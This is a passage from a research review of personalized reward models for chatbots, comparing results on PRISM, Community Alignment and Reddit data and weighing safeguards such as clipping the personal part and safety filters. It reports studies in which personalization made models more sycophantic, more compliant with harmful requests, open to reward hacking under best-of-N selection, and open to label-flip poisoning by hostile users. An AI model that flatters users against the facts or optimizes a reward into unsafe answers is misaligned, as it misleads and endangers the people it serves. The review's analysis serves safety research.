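| PRISM (Rezk and colleagues) | PReF, 74.3% | Pooled, 77.9% | −3.6 |
| Community Alignment (Eldagla and colleagues) | Reward Basis Decomposition, about 67% | Same model without personal parts, about 67% | 0.0 |
| Reddit, 40 workers (Bose and colleagues) | LoRe, 66.5% | Pooled, 63.7% | +2.8 |
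| Reddit, 5 workers (Liu and colleagues) | P-ShareLoRA, 74.65% | Best existing method, 73.25% | +1.4 |
| Reddit, two styles (Rezk and colleagues) | PAL, 87.0% | Pooled, 73.7% | +13.3 |

Accuracies from different rows aren't comparable. On PRISM, Rezk and colleagues' pooled model scored 77.9%, while Eldagla and colleagues' shared direction scored 63.3%, even though its embeddings came from a much larger model. This gap is larger than most of the gains in the table. The two teams must have prepared the comparisons or divided the users differently.

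*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 2,830 questions, each from a different user. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed a list of things the user wanted and one that deliberately ignored it. General reward models, which received no information about the user, picked the response that followed the list up to 75.9% of the time. Personalized models that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned on other data scored between 49% and 68%, below most of the general models.

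This result is only limited evidence about personal parts. The benchmark has one question per user, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt methods that normally learn from several comparisons by the same person. By default, they also left the user's history out of the input. The pairs aren't people's own choices, and annotators rated the rejected responses 0.3 to 0.7 points lower out of 5 on factuality, relevance and helpfulness. A general model could use this difference to pick the right response without knowing anything about the user.

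Ma and colleagues also gave the models the user's history. Adding it as raw text lowered accuracy. When a second model first turned the history into a list of what the user probably wanted, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the score without any history. Information about the user can therefore help, but these reward models couldn't extract it from the raw text.

### Whether better predictions lead to better responses

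A reward model that predicts people's choices more accurately may not give them better responses. Rezk and colleagues used their reward models to guide a language model as it wrote, by adding a multiple of the reward to the log probability of each candidate token. They then checked how often this combined score ranked the chosen response above the rejected one. On the Reddit data, PReF's combined score was right only about half the time, while the language model without guidance was right 65% of the time. LoRe's combined score was right 81% of the time, nearly as often as its reward model alone. Ranking the methods by reward accuracy gave a much different order from ranking them by combined-score accuracy, with a correlation of only 0.08 to 0.31, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

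Rezk and colleagues also tested generated text by having models write titles for researchers' abstracts and comparing these with the researchers' own titles. Reward models whose accuracies differed by 20 points led to titles of almost the same quality. For language models with at least 3 billion parameters, putting a few of the user's earlier comparisons in the prompt worked better than using any of the reward models. However, the reward models guided the choice of each token, which is a hard test for models that learned from complete responses. Rezk and colleagues didn't use best-of-N selection, which scores complete responses, because they considered it too slow.

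Ma and colleagues tested both best-of-N selection, with 16 candidates, and PPO training. The rank correlation between a reward model's score on their benchmark and the quality of the responses it produced was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. Correlations of this size among six reward models could easily arise by chance, although they describe the relationship as strong.

Simulated users and automated judges can make personalization look more useful than it is. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), language models wrote responses tailored to facts about 50 real chatbot users. Human annotators judged the tailored response no better than a generic one in 54.6% of cases, while language models acting as judges widely preferred the tailored responses. The annotators weren't the users themselves, so they may have missed some improvements. The study also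 tailored responses through the prompt instead of a reward model. Still, these results are a reason to discount gains measured only with simulated people, such as those Li and colleagues measured using GPT-4o in place of PRISM participants.

### Why the personal part might add nothing

The simplest explanation is that people in these datasets mostly agree. Bose and colleagues' simulated users show how much this matters. They gave each user a mixture of ten existing reward models. When most users followed a single one of the ten, LoRe beat the pooled reward by 7.4 points. When users' mixtures were more alike, the lead shrank to 2.8 points. (The formatting fault may or may not affect these figures.)

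Yet the shared part still gets about a third of real choices wrong, and existing data can't show whether those errors come from differences in taste or from people's inconsistency. Developers could find out by asking people to judge the same pairs twice. If the two judgments are independent and people repeat only 56% of their choices, no model could predict more than about 67% of them, and the shared part would already be at the limit; if they repeat 90%, a perfect model of each person would predict at least 90%, leaving much for a personal part to learn.

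Agreement among users can also make the basis functions harder to learn. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* studies how varied users must be for efficient learning when rewards are weighted sums of shared functions, as in LoRe. Suppose there are two functions and every user weights both by 1. Training could add an error to the first function and subtract the same error from the second without changing anyone's reward, so no amount of data from these users would reveal the error. For a new user with weights of 1 and −1, the predicted reward would be off by twice that error. If half of the original users had those weights, their choices would have revealed the error.

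The paper's condition is that users' weights must cover every direction in which an error could change someone's best response. A sufficient version uses the average of wwᵀ over users, where w is a user's list of weights, and requires this matrix to have full rank. In the example, the average is

[1 1; 1 1] if all users have weights (1, 1), and [1 0; 0 1] if half have weights (1, −1).

The first matrix has rank 1 and the second has rank 2. If a learner keeps refitting its model and favouring high-reward responses, the total reward it loses stays bounded when the condition holds, but grows at least logarithmically with the number of interactions when it fails.

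This theory explains how a lack of variety could make personalization fail, but it doesn't show that this happened on PRISM or Community Alignment. The paper tests its predictions only in simulations with 10 to 100 users. Its proofs assume that each user's best response beats the next best by at least a fixed amount. Researchers use both datasets as data collected in advance, and the paper's theorem for that case relies on this assumption and some technical ones, but not on the diversity condition. Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee that personalization helps. If there is only one function and every user has a weight of 1 on it, the matrix has full rank, but a pooled model is enough.

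Another possibility is that users supplied too few comparisons. This is plausible for PRISM, but less so for Community Alignment, where even people with 250 comparisons gained nothing. The model also needed only 15 comparisons per person to learn the planted preferences on PRISM. But those preferences all lay along one direction, so comparisons from a thousand users helped to find it. If real preferences lie along many directions, with only a few people on each, the model would need more data to find them and might need more than the 20 basis functions that Eldagla and colleagues allowed.

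The frozen embeddings could also lack the information needed to predict individual choices, as Barreto and colleagues suspect of features learned from pooled choices. Eldagla and colleagues' two planted tests don't address this, because they built the information in. In one test they added the preference to the embeddings, and in the other they computed the synthetic users' choices from the embeddings. Rezk and colleagues' results count somewhat against this explanation, because their networks could adapt to the data and the pooled model still performed best on PRISM. However, those networks had only half a billion parameters and few comparisons per user, so larger ones might do better.

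Finally, real tastes may be too weak to show up in accuracy, because small personal margins rarely reverse a predicted choice. Suppose shared margins follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives the shared part an accuracy of about 67%, as on Community Alignment. Suppose also that each user's taste shifts every margin up or down by d. For small d, the personal part changes the prediction in a fraction of about 0.4d of comparisons. In those comparisons, its accuracy is higher than the shared part's by d/4 on average, so overall accuracy rises by about 0.1d².

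| Size of personal margin | Gain in accuracy from knowing it exactly |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 points |
| 0.2 | 0.4 points |
| 0.4 | 1.6 points |
| 0.8 | 5.9 points |

Differences between the runs of Eldagla and colleagues had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. A gain from correctly learning typical margins of 0.8 would have been obvious, but a gain from margins of 0.1 would have been too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. For Community Alignment, weak tastes and unsuitable embeddings therefore seem more likely explanations than a shortage of comparisons. For PRISM, the evidence doesn't favour any one explanation.

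### What this means for limiting the personal part

On Community Alignment, developers could clip the personal part to zero and lose no measurable accuracy. On PRISM, a tight limit would probably reduce accuracy only slightly. These results don't apply to people with strong, opposing tastes. For the 60 synthetic users, replacing their own directions with a single shared one would reduce accuracy from 91% to 52%. Developers can test how much the personal part matters for their own users as Eldagla and colleagues did, by removing the personal parts from a trained model and measuring accuracy again.

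But a personal part that doesn't improve accuracy can still change what a chatbot writes. By the calculation above, if the model gives users personal margins of 0.1 that are unrelated to their tastes, accuracy falls by only about 0.1 points, which no test described here would detect. With β at 0.1, such margins still change the odds between two responses by a factor of 2.7. If the 1.2-point loss after five comparisons is real, it corresponds to such margins of about 0.35, which change the odds by a factor of more than 30.

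Average accuracy is also a poor guide to rare but important cases. If one comparison in a thousand involved a dangerous response, the 9,010 held-out comparisons would include about nine such cases. A personal part that reversed the model's preference in all nine would lower accuracy by at most 0.1 points, less than the normal variation between runs. Developers have to test safety separately to find such errors.

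## Do these designs preserve safety and honesty in practice?

No one appears to have published a test of whether a reward model with a shared part and a personal part still ranks safe and true answers first after it is fitted to individual users. The closest evidence comes from separate reward models for each user, which have no shared part, and from chatbots given a user profile in their prompt. Personalization made both less safe or less honest in some experiments, but these results don't apply directly to reward models with a shared part.

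### The personalization tax

Dong and colleagues measured the personalization tax by testing a reward model before and after fine-tuning it on individual users' choices. Others had already trained the model to do well on safety and reasoning. The test, RewardBench, is a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response, and a model passes an item if it scores the better response higher. In the safety items, for example, the better response to a dangerous request is a refusal.

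For five workers who compared Reddit summaries, safety and reasoning scores stayed about the same, and so did accuracy in predicting the workers' choices. On two datasets of simulated users, predictions improved considerably, but safety and reasoning scores fell by as much as 20%.

In one of the simulated datasets, P-SOUPS, users differed only in the expertise, amount of information and style they wanted. None of these preferences concerned safety, yet models fitted to them became worse at judging safety. Training probably changed weights that the safety judgments also relied on, while the new comparisons contained little to preserve those judgments. If so, developers can't avoid this decline just by limiting users to harmless requests about style.

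Dong and colleagues link the tax to disagreement between users, but the type of disagreement seems to matter. At least 30% of users disagreed with the majority on 27% of the Reddit pairs, compared with only 16% of the pairs in Personal-LLM, the second simulated dataset. However, one Personal-LLM user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time, while every Reddit worker agreed with it at least 81% of the time. A model fitted to that Personal-LLM user has to learn judgments that mostly differ from the majority's.

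The experiment shows the risk of personalization without limits, because each user had a separate model that nothing tied to a shared one. In a summary table, Dong and colleagues also mark P-RLHF and variational preference learning as lacking protection against the tax, but the experiment they describe used separate models. The experiment also compared each model only with its own starting point. A model given the same amount of further training on everyone's pooled choices might have lost some safety too, in which case part of the tax comes from further training rather than personalization.

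### What tests of the shared designs have measured

Papers on the shared designs mostly report how well a model predicts choices or how well responses match a user's taste. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only prediction accuracy and didn't train a chatbot on the rewards or evaluate any text. They also warn that a reward learned from one person's limited feedback may be easier to exploit than an ordinary one. *Personalized RewardBench*, the benchmark from Ma and colleagues, doesn't include RewardBench's safety test.

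Evidence about the shared part is indirect. Li and colleagues suggested that e_0 might hold common standards of safety but didn't test this, and the weak alignment between the population direction and a safety vector is hard to interpret. Eldagla and colleagues also compared the population direction with the pretrained head using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into many narrower features. The two directions shared almost none of their top features. Fitting a model to new choices may therefore change what it rewards even if every personal part is zero, so safety tests have to include the shared part on its own.

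The personal part may also learn a person's preferences about safety directly. According to *P-GenRM* (2026), a paper on another personalized reward model, PRISM's criteria for describing preferences include factuality and safety as well as style. A model trained on such data could correctly learn that a particular person cares little about factuality. This would improve its predictions of that person's preferences, but its reward would also favour false answers more often.

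Hostile users are another gap. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes attacks that reverse a small, carefully chosen set of preference labels to steer a language model towards behaviour the attacker wants. It proposes training methods that tolerate a limited number of reversed labels, but these have no personal part. In a shared design, hostile choices can affect the attacker's own reward and everyone else's. With the penalties that Eldagla and colleagues used for 200 users, a comparison affects other users' rewards nearly as much as it affects the reward of the user who made it. Limiting the personal part doesn't reduce the effect on other users and can increase it, because choices that the personal part isn't allowed to fit change the shared part instead.

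### Profiles, memories and flattery

Researchers have tested honesty and safety more directly in chatbots whose prompt describes the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user when the situation calls for correction or disagreement. They wrote 3,298 messages, each tailored to a simulated person and containing a claim labeled in advance as false, disputed or unverifiable. They gave the messages to 14 language models with and without a paragraph describing the person.

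The description raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of a different person made little difference, so the effect came from the match between the description and the message, not from the extra text in the prompt. When a long conversation about science and mathematics separated the description from the message, the rate was only 2.4 points higher than with no added text.

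Two other papers report similar problems. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), in most categories, chatbots with harmless memories of a user complied with harmful requests more often than chatbots without memories. Systems that stored detailed memories became less safe than one that stored more abstract summaries. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) finds that personalization can make chatbots state falsehoods that match a user's misconceptions. Its remedy monitors the model's internal activations for signs that personal information is distorting a factual answer. It then corrects the answer as the model generates it and leaves other personalization in place.

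These chatbots used information about the user but had no personal reward, so their results don't predict how a shared design would behave. A personal reward would have to learn sycophancy from people's choices, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked whether people prefer responses that agree with them. They scored how much the responses in three datasets of human choices agreed with the user. They then took the share of comparisons in which the chosen response agreed more and subtracted the share in which it agreed less.

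| Dataset | All comparisons | False moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | −2.3 |

On Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable response when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was false, so a shared part trained on those choices is unlikely to learn to reward flattery. One trained on Chatbot Arena is more likely to. But we can infer little from these averages about the personal part, which is meant to fit people who differ from the average. Even in a population with no overall preference for flattery, some users may consistently choose it, and an accurate personal part will reward it for them. The preference for agreement was in fact stronger in conversations where the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement.

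### Selecting or training answers with a personal reward

A reward's flaws matter more once a chatbot maximizes it. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, studied best-of-N selection with personal rewards. A language model with 4 billion parameters read samples of a user's writing and produced up to 30 candidates for each task, such as writing a headline or a product review. A reward model then picked one. Zhang and He measured quality by how much the chosen text overlapped with what the user had written.

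They show that the average quality of the selected response is approximately

μ + ρ·s·√(2 ln N),

where μ is the average quality of the candidates, s is their spread, and ρ is the correlation between the reward and true quality. A perfect reward has a ρ of 1. If ρ is zero, extra candidates don't help, and if it's negative, each extra candidate makes the selected response worse on average.

Ordinary reward models did badly in two ways. The first was user-level collapse, in which the model gives nearly the same score to everything for a given user. Separate models had a higher average correlation with quality than a pooled model, but on product reviews they collapsed for 25% of users, while the pooled model collapsed for none. Collapse was most common among users whose candidates differed little in quality, which left the model with little to learn from.

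The second, query-level reward hacking, occurs when the reward ranks the candidates for a particular request backwards, so that its correlation with quality is negative. On titles for academic papers, this happened for 46% of requests with the pooled model and 37% with separate ones. If a is the share of users with collapse and h the share of requests with a negative correlation, the formula's ρ becomes

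(1 − a)·[(1 − h)·ρ₊ − h·|ρ₋|],

where ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the average correlations on the good and bad requests. Averaged over the five tasks, a was 15% and h was 25% for separate models. With correlations of 0.5 and −0.5, for example, the result is 0.21, so selection achieves only about a fifth of the possible gain.

Zhang and He's remedy is to have the reward model predict a variance v as well as a score m. For a response with true quality q, training minimizes

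½ log v + (q − m)²/(2v).

The pull on the score is proportional to (m − q)/v, where v is the variance, so a response with a variance of 4 has a quarter of the influence of one with a variance of 1 and the same m − q. The model learns high variances for examples it can't predict well, so those examples distort its scores less. The logarithm stops it from making every variance large. On average, collapse fell from 15% of users to none, and backwards rankings fell from 25% of requests to 6%. With 30 candidates, selection achieved between 51% and 84% of the possible gain, depending on the task.

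The remedy uses the variance only during training, so it neither limits the personal reward nor makes selection more cautious for uncertain users. It also makes the reward better at finding text that resembles the user's own, but not necessarily safer. If a user's past reviews contain false claims, a closer match may contain them too. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) found the same contrast between reward models with up to 64 candidates. General reward models mostly stopped improving or got worse as candidates were added, while a small model trained to recognize users' own writing kept improving. This paper also measured overlap with users' texts, not truth or safety.

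The formula gives a rough idea of how selecting responses by personalized reward could affect safety. Suppose the reward has a correlation of −0.2 with safety among the candidates for a prompt, both scores follow a normal distribution, and 1% of candidates are unsafe. Picking the highest reward among 30 candidates lowers the average safety score by about 0.4 standard deviations and raises the chance of an unsafe response to about 2.6%. With 1,000 candidates, the chance is about 4.4%. A weak conflict between taste and safety can therefore matter when the response is chosen from many candidates, even if it barely affects the model's accuracy on pairs.

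Training can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make a model agree inappropriately. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on scores from an AI judge whose instructions either emphasized or suppressed one of these values. To emphasize supportiveness, the instructions told the judge to reward responses that validated the user's views. After 10 training steps, models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than models trained to suppress them. After 1,000 steps, the gap was 3.0 points. Among 20 random values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. A personal part that rewards supportiveness could have the same effect for one user, although nobody has trained a chatbot on such a reward and measured it.

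### Which behaviours should be personal?

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that chatbots should personalize within fixed bounds. They should freely adapt style, tone, length, format and technical level to each user, but adapt on sensitive or value-laden topics only with safeguards, such as letting users inspect and correct what the system has learned about them. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm to others should stay the same for everyone. Kirk and colleagues proposed "personalisation within bounds" in a 2023 preprint, which Gârbacea cites, and developed the idea in a 2024 paper on the benefits, risks and bounds of personalized alignment.

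Gârbacea decides what can be personalized by asking who is affected. A preference for short sentences mainly affects the person who has it, while misinformation and dangerous instructions can affect other people. Common standards would still apply to everyone, which answers the objection that personalization destroys them. Cai and colleagues also see a tension between individual preferences and social norms, and their Meta Reward Modeling has no explicit safety constraints.

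Style is harder to separate from safety in a reward model, because the two often change together. A user who likes short answers may get instructions for a medicine without the warning about overdoses. A user who asks for expert-level answers may not be told about a precaution that experts take for granted. A personal part that rewards brevity or expertise can therefore lower the score of the safer response, even though neither preference is about safety. P-SOUPS users had only preferences of this kind, and models fitted to them still became less safe.

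What is safe can also differ between people. Someone who is grieving after a suicide may need a film recommender to avoid stories that would be harmless to most viewers. *SafeCRS* (2026) trains recommenders to respect such individual needs, and human reviewers judged that fewer than 0.5% of its top-ten recommendations violated them. Keeping safety identical for everyone would rule out this kind of adjustment. Developers could instead set a common minimum and let the personal part make a chatbot more careful for one user, but never less careful than that minimum.

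### A small personal part or a separate constraint?

Developers could enforce a common minimum by keeping the personal part small or by adding a separate safety model. The argument for keeping the personal part small is that the shared part already prefers safe and true answers by wide margins. If developers clip personal scores to between −c and c, no user's choices can reverse a shared margin above 2c. This requires no list of forbidden content, so it also covers dangers nobody thought to define, as long as the shared part ranks them correctly. On Community Alignment, removing the personal part did not measurably reduce accuracy, so a tight limit would have little effect on accuracy there.

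The main objection is that a small personal part can at best preserve the shared part's safety, and the shared part may be flawed. For example, it may score a flattering falsehood higher than a correction, or score the two almost equally.

A separate constraint avoids this dependence because developers can train it on safety labels instead of users' preferences. Cai and colleagues suggest using a filter as the constraint. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) builds the constraint into the reward. One model scores safety and another scores helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores. A response with a safety score of 0 therefore gets no reward, however helpful it is. Developers could personalize this method by making only the helpfulness score depend on the user.

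Multiplying the scores would not protect every user equally, though. If a user's helpfulness score for the warning about bleach is 0.9, the warning's reward is 0.9 and the dangerous answer's is 0. With β at 0.1, training then multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the warning rather than the dangerous answer by about 8,000. For a user who dislikes warnings and gives this one only 0.05, the factor is 1.6, because the two rewards are nearly equal. A partly unsafe response can also get a higher reward than a fully safe one. With a safety score of 0.6 and a helpfulness score of 0.9, it gets 0.54, while a fully safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.5 gets 0.5.

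Filters make errors, and optimization can exploit them. Wachi and colleagues found that selecting among more candidates increased the share of unsafe responses that had passed a filter. Filtering for honesty is especially difficult because agreeing with a user is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave their automated sycophancy grader information about whether each claim was true, and it still disagreed with the majority of human raters on 8% of examples. A deployed filter would usually have to determine whether the claim was true without being given that information.

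Developers may need both safeguards because they help with different problems. Suppose the shared policy gives an unsafe response 1% of the time, and a filter blocks 19 of every 20 unsafe responses and no safe ones. With β at 0.1, clipping the personal part at 0.115 lets it multiply the odds of an unsafe response by at most 10, while clipping it at 0.5 allows a factor of up to 22,000. The table shows the highest possible share of unsafe responses among those that reach the user.

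| | No personal part | Clip of 0.115 | Clip of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1% | 9% | 99.6% |
| Filter | 0.05% | 0.5% | 92% |

These are worst cases, in which the personal part favours the unsafe responses that the filter misses. Real users would rarely come close to them, but a hostile one might. With the looser clip, the filter provides little protection in the worst case, because training can concentrate on the filter's mistakes. With the tighter clip, the filter cuts the maximum from 9% to 0.5%. A small personal part is therefore sufficient only if the shared policy is already safe enough, and a filter is sufficient only if its errors are very rare or the personal part can't exploit them.

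### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could settle much of this by measuring safety margins before and after personalization. They would need pairs of responses to the same prompt in which one is clearly safer or more accurate. Some pairs should match in length and style, to show whether personalization changes the reward for safety itself. In others, the user's taste should conflict with safety, as when the user prefers short answers and the dangerous answer is shorter. To test for sycophancy, researchers would also need pairs in which one response corrects a user's false claim and the other endorses it.

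The models should range from rank 1 to rank 20, with no penalty, a moderate one and a strong one, and with clips from 0.1 up to no clip. Comparing them with four other models would show where any damage comes from: the pretrained head, the shared part alone, a separate model for each user, and a pooled model with the same amount of further training. The pooled model would make it possible to separate damage caused by personalization from damage caused by further training, which wasn't possible in Dong and colleagues' experiment.

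Researchers should test these designs on simulated users as well as real ones, because the personal parts fitted to real users from PRISM or Community Alignment barely affect predictions. The simulated users should include some with strong tastes in style, some who always choose the response that agrees with them, and some hostile users who always choose the unsafe response. Researchers should test the hostile users both as newcomers, who can affect only their own rewards, and as members of the training group, who can also affect the shared part.

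The main result would be how much the safe response's lead changes for each user and pair. An average could hide a few serious reversals, so researchers should also report the share of pairs reversed for the worst-affected user. Detecting rare reversals takes many pairs. If a model reverses none of 300 independent pairs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true reversal rate is still about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs without a reversal.

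For a clipped model, researchers can get part of the answer before fitting any users by counting how many of the shared part's safety margins are smaller than 2c. If almost none are, and the simulated users still get most of the style they want, a small personal part is enough to preserve the ranking. Developers need a separate constraint if many margins are smaller than 2c, if protecting them requires a clip so tight that personalization stops working, or if the shared part prefers unsafe answers before any personalization.

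A second stage should test the responses themselves, since ranking prepared pairs correctly doesn't guarantee safe behaviour under optimization. Researchers could use each reward to pick the best of 1 to 256 candidate responses, train chatbots on the same rewards at several values of β, and repeat both with a safety filter. People, or a safety model not used in the filter, should then judge the results. If unsafe responses become more common as selection gets stronger, even with a tight clip and a filter, neither safeguard is sufficient at the settings tested.
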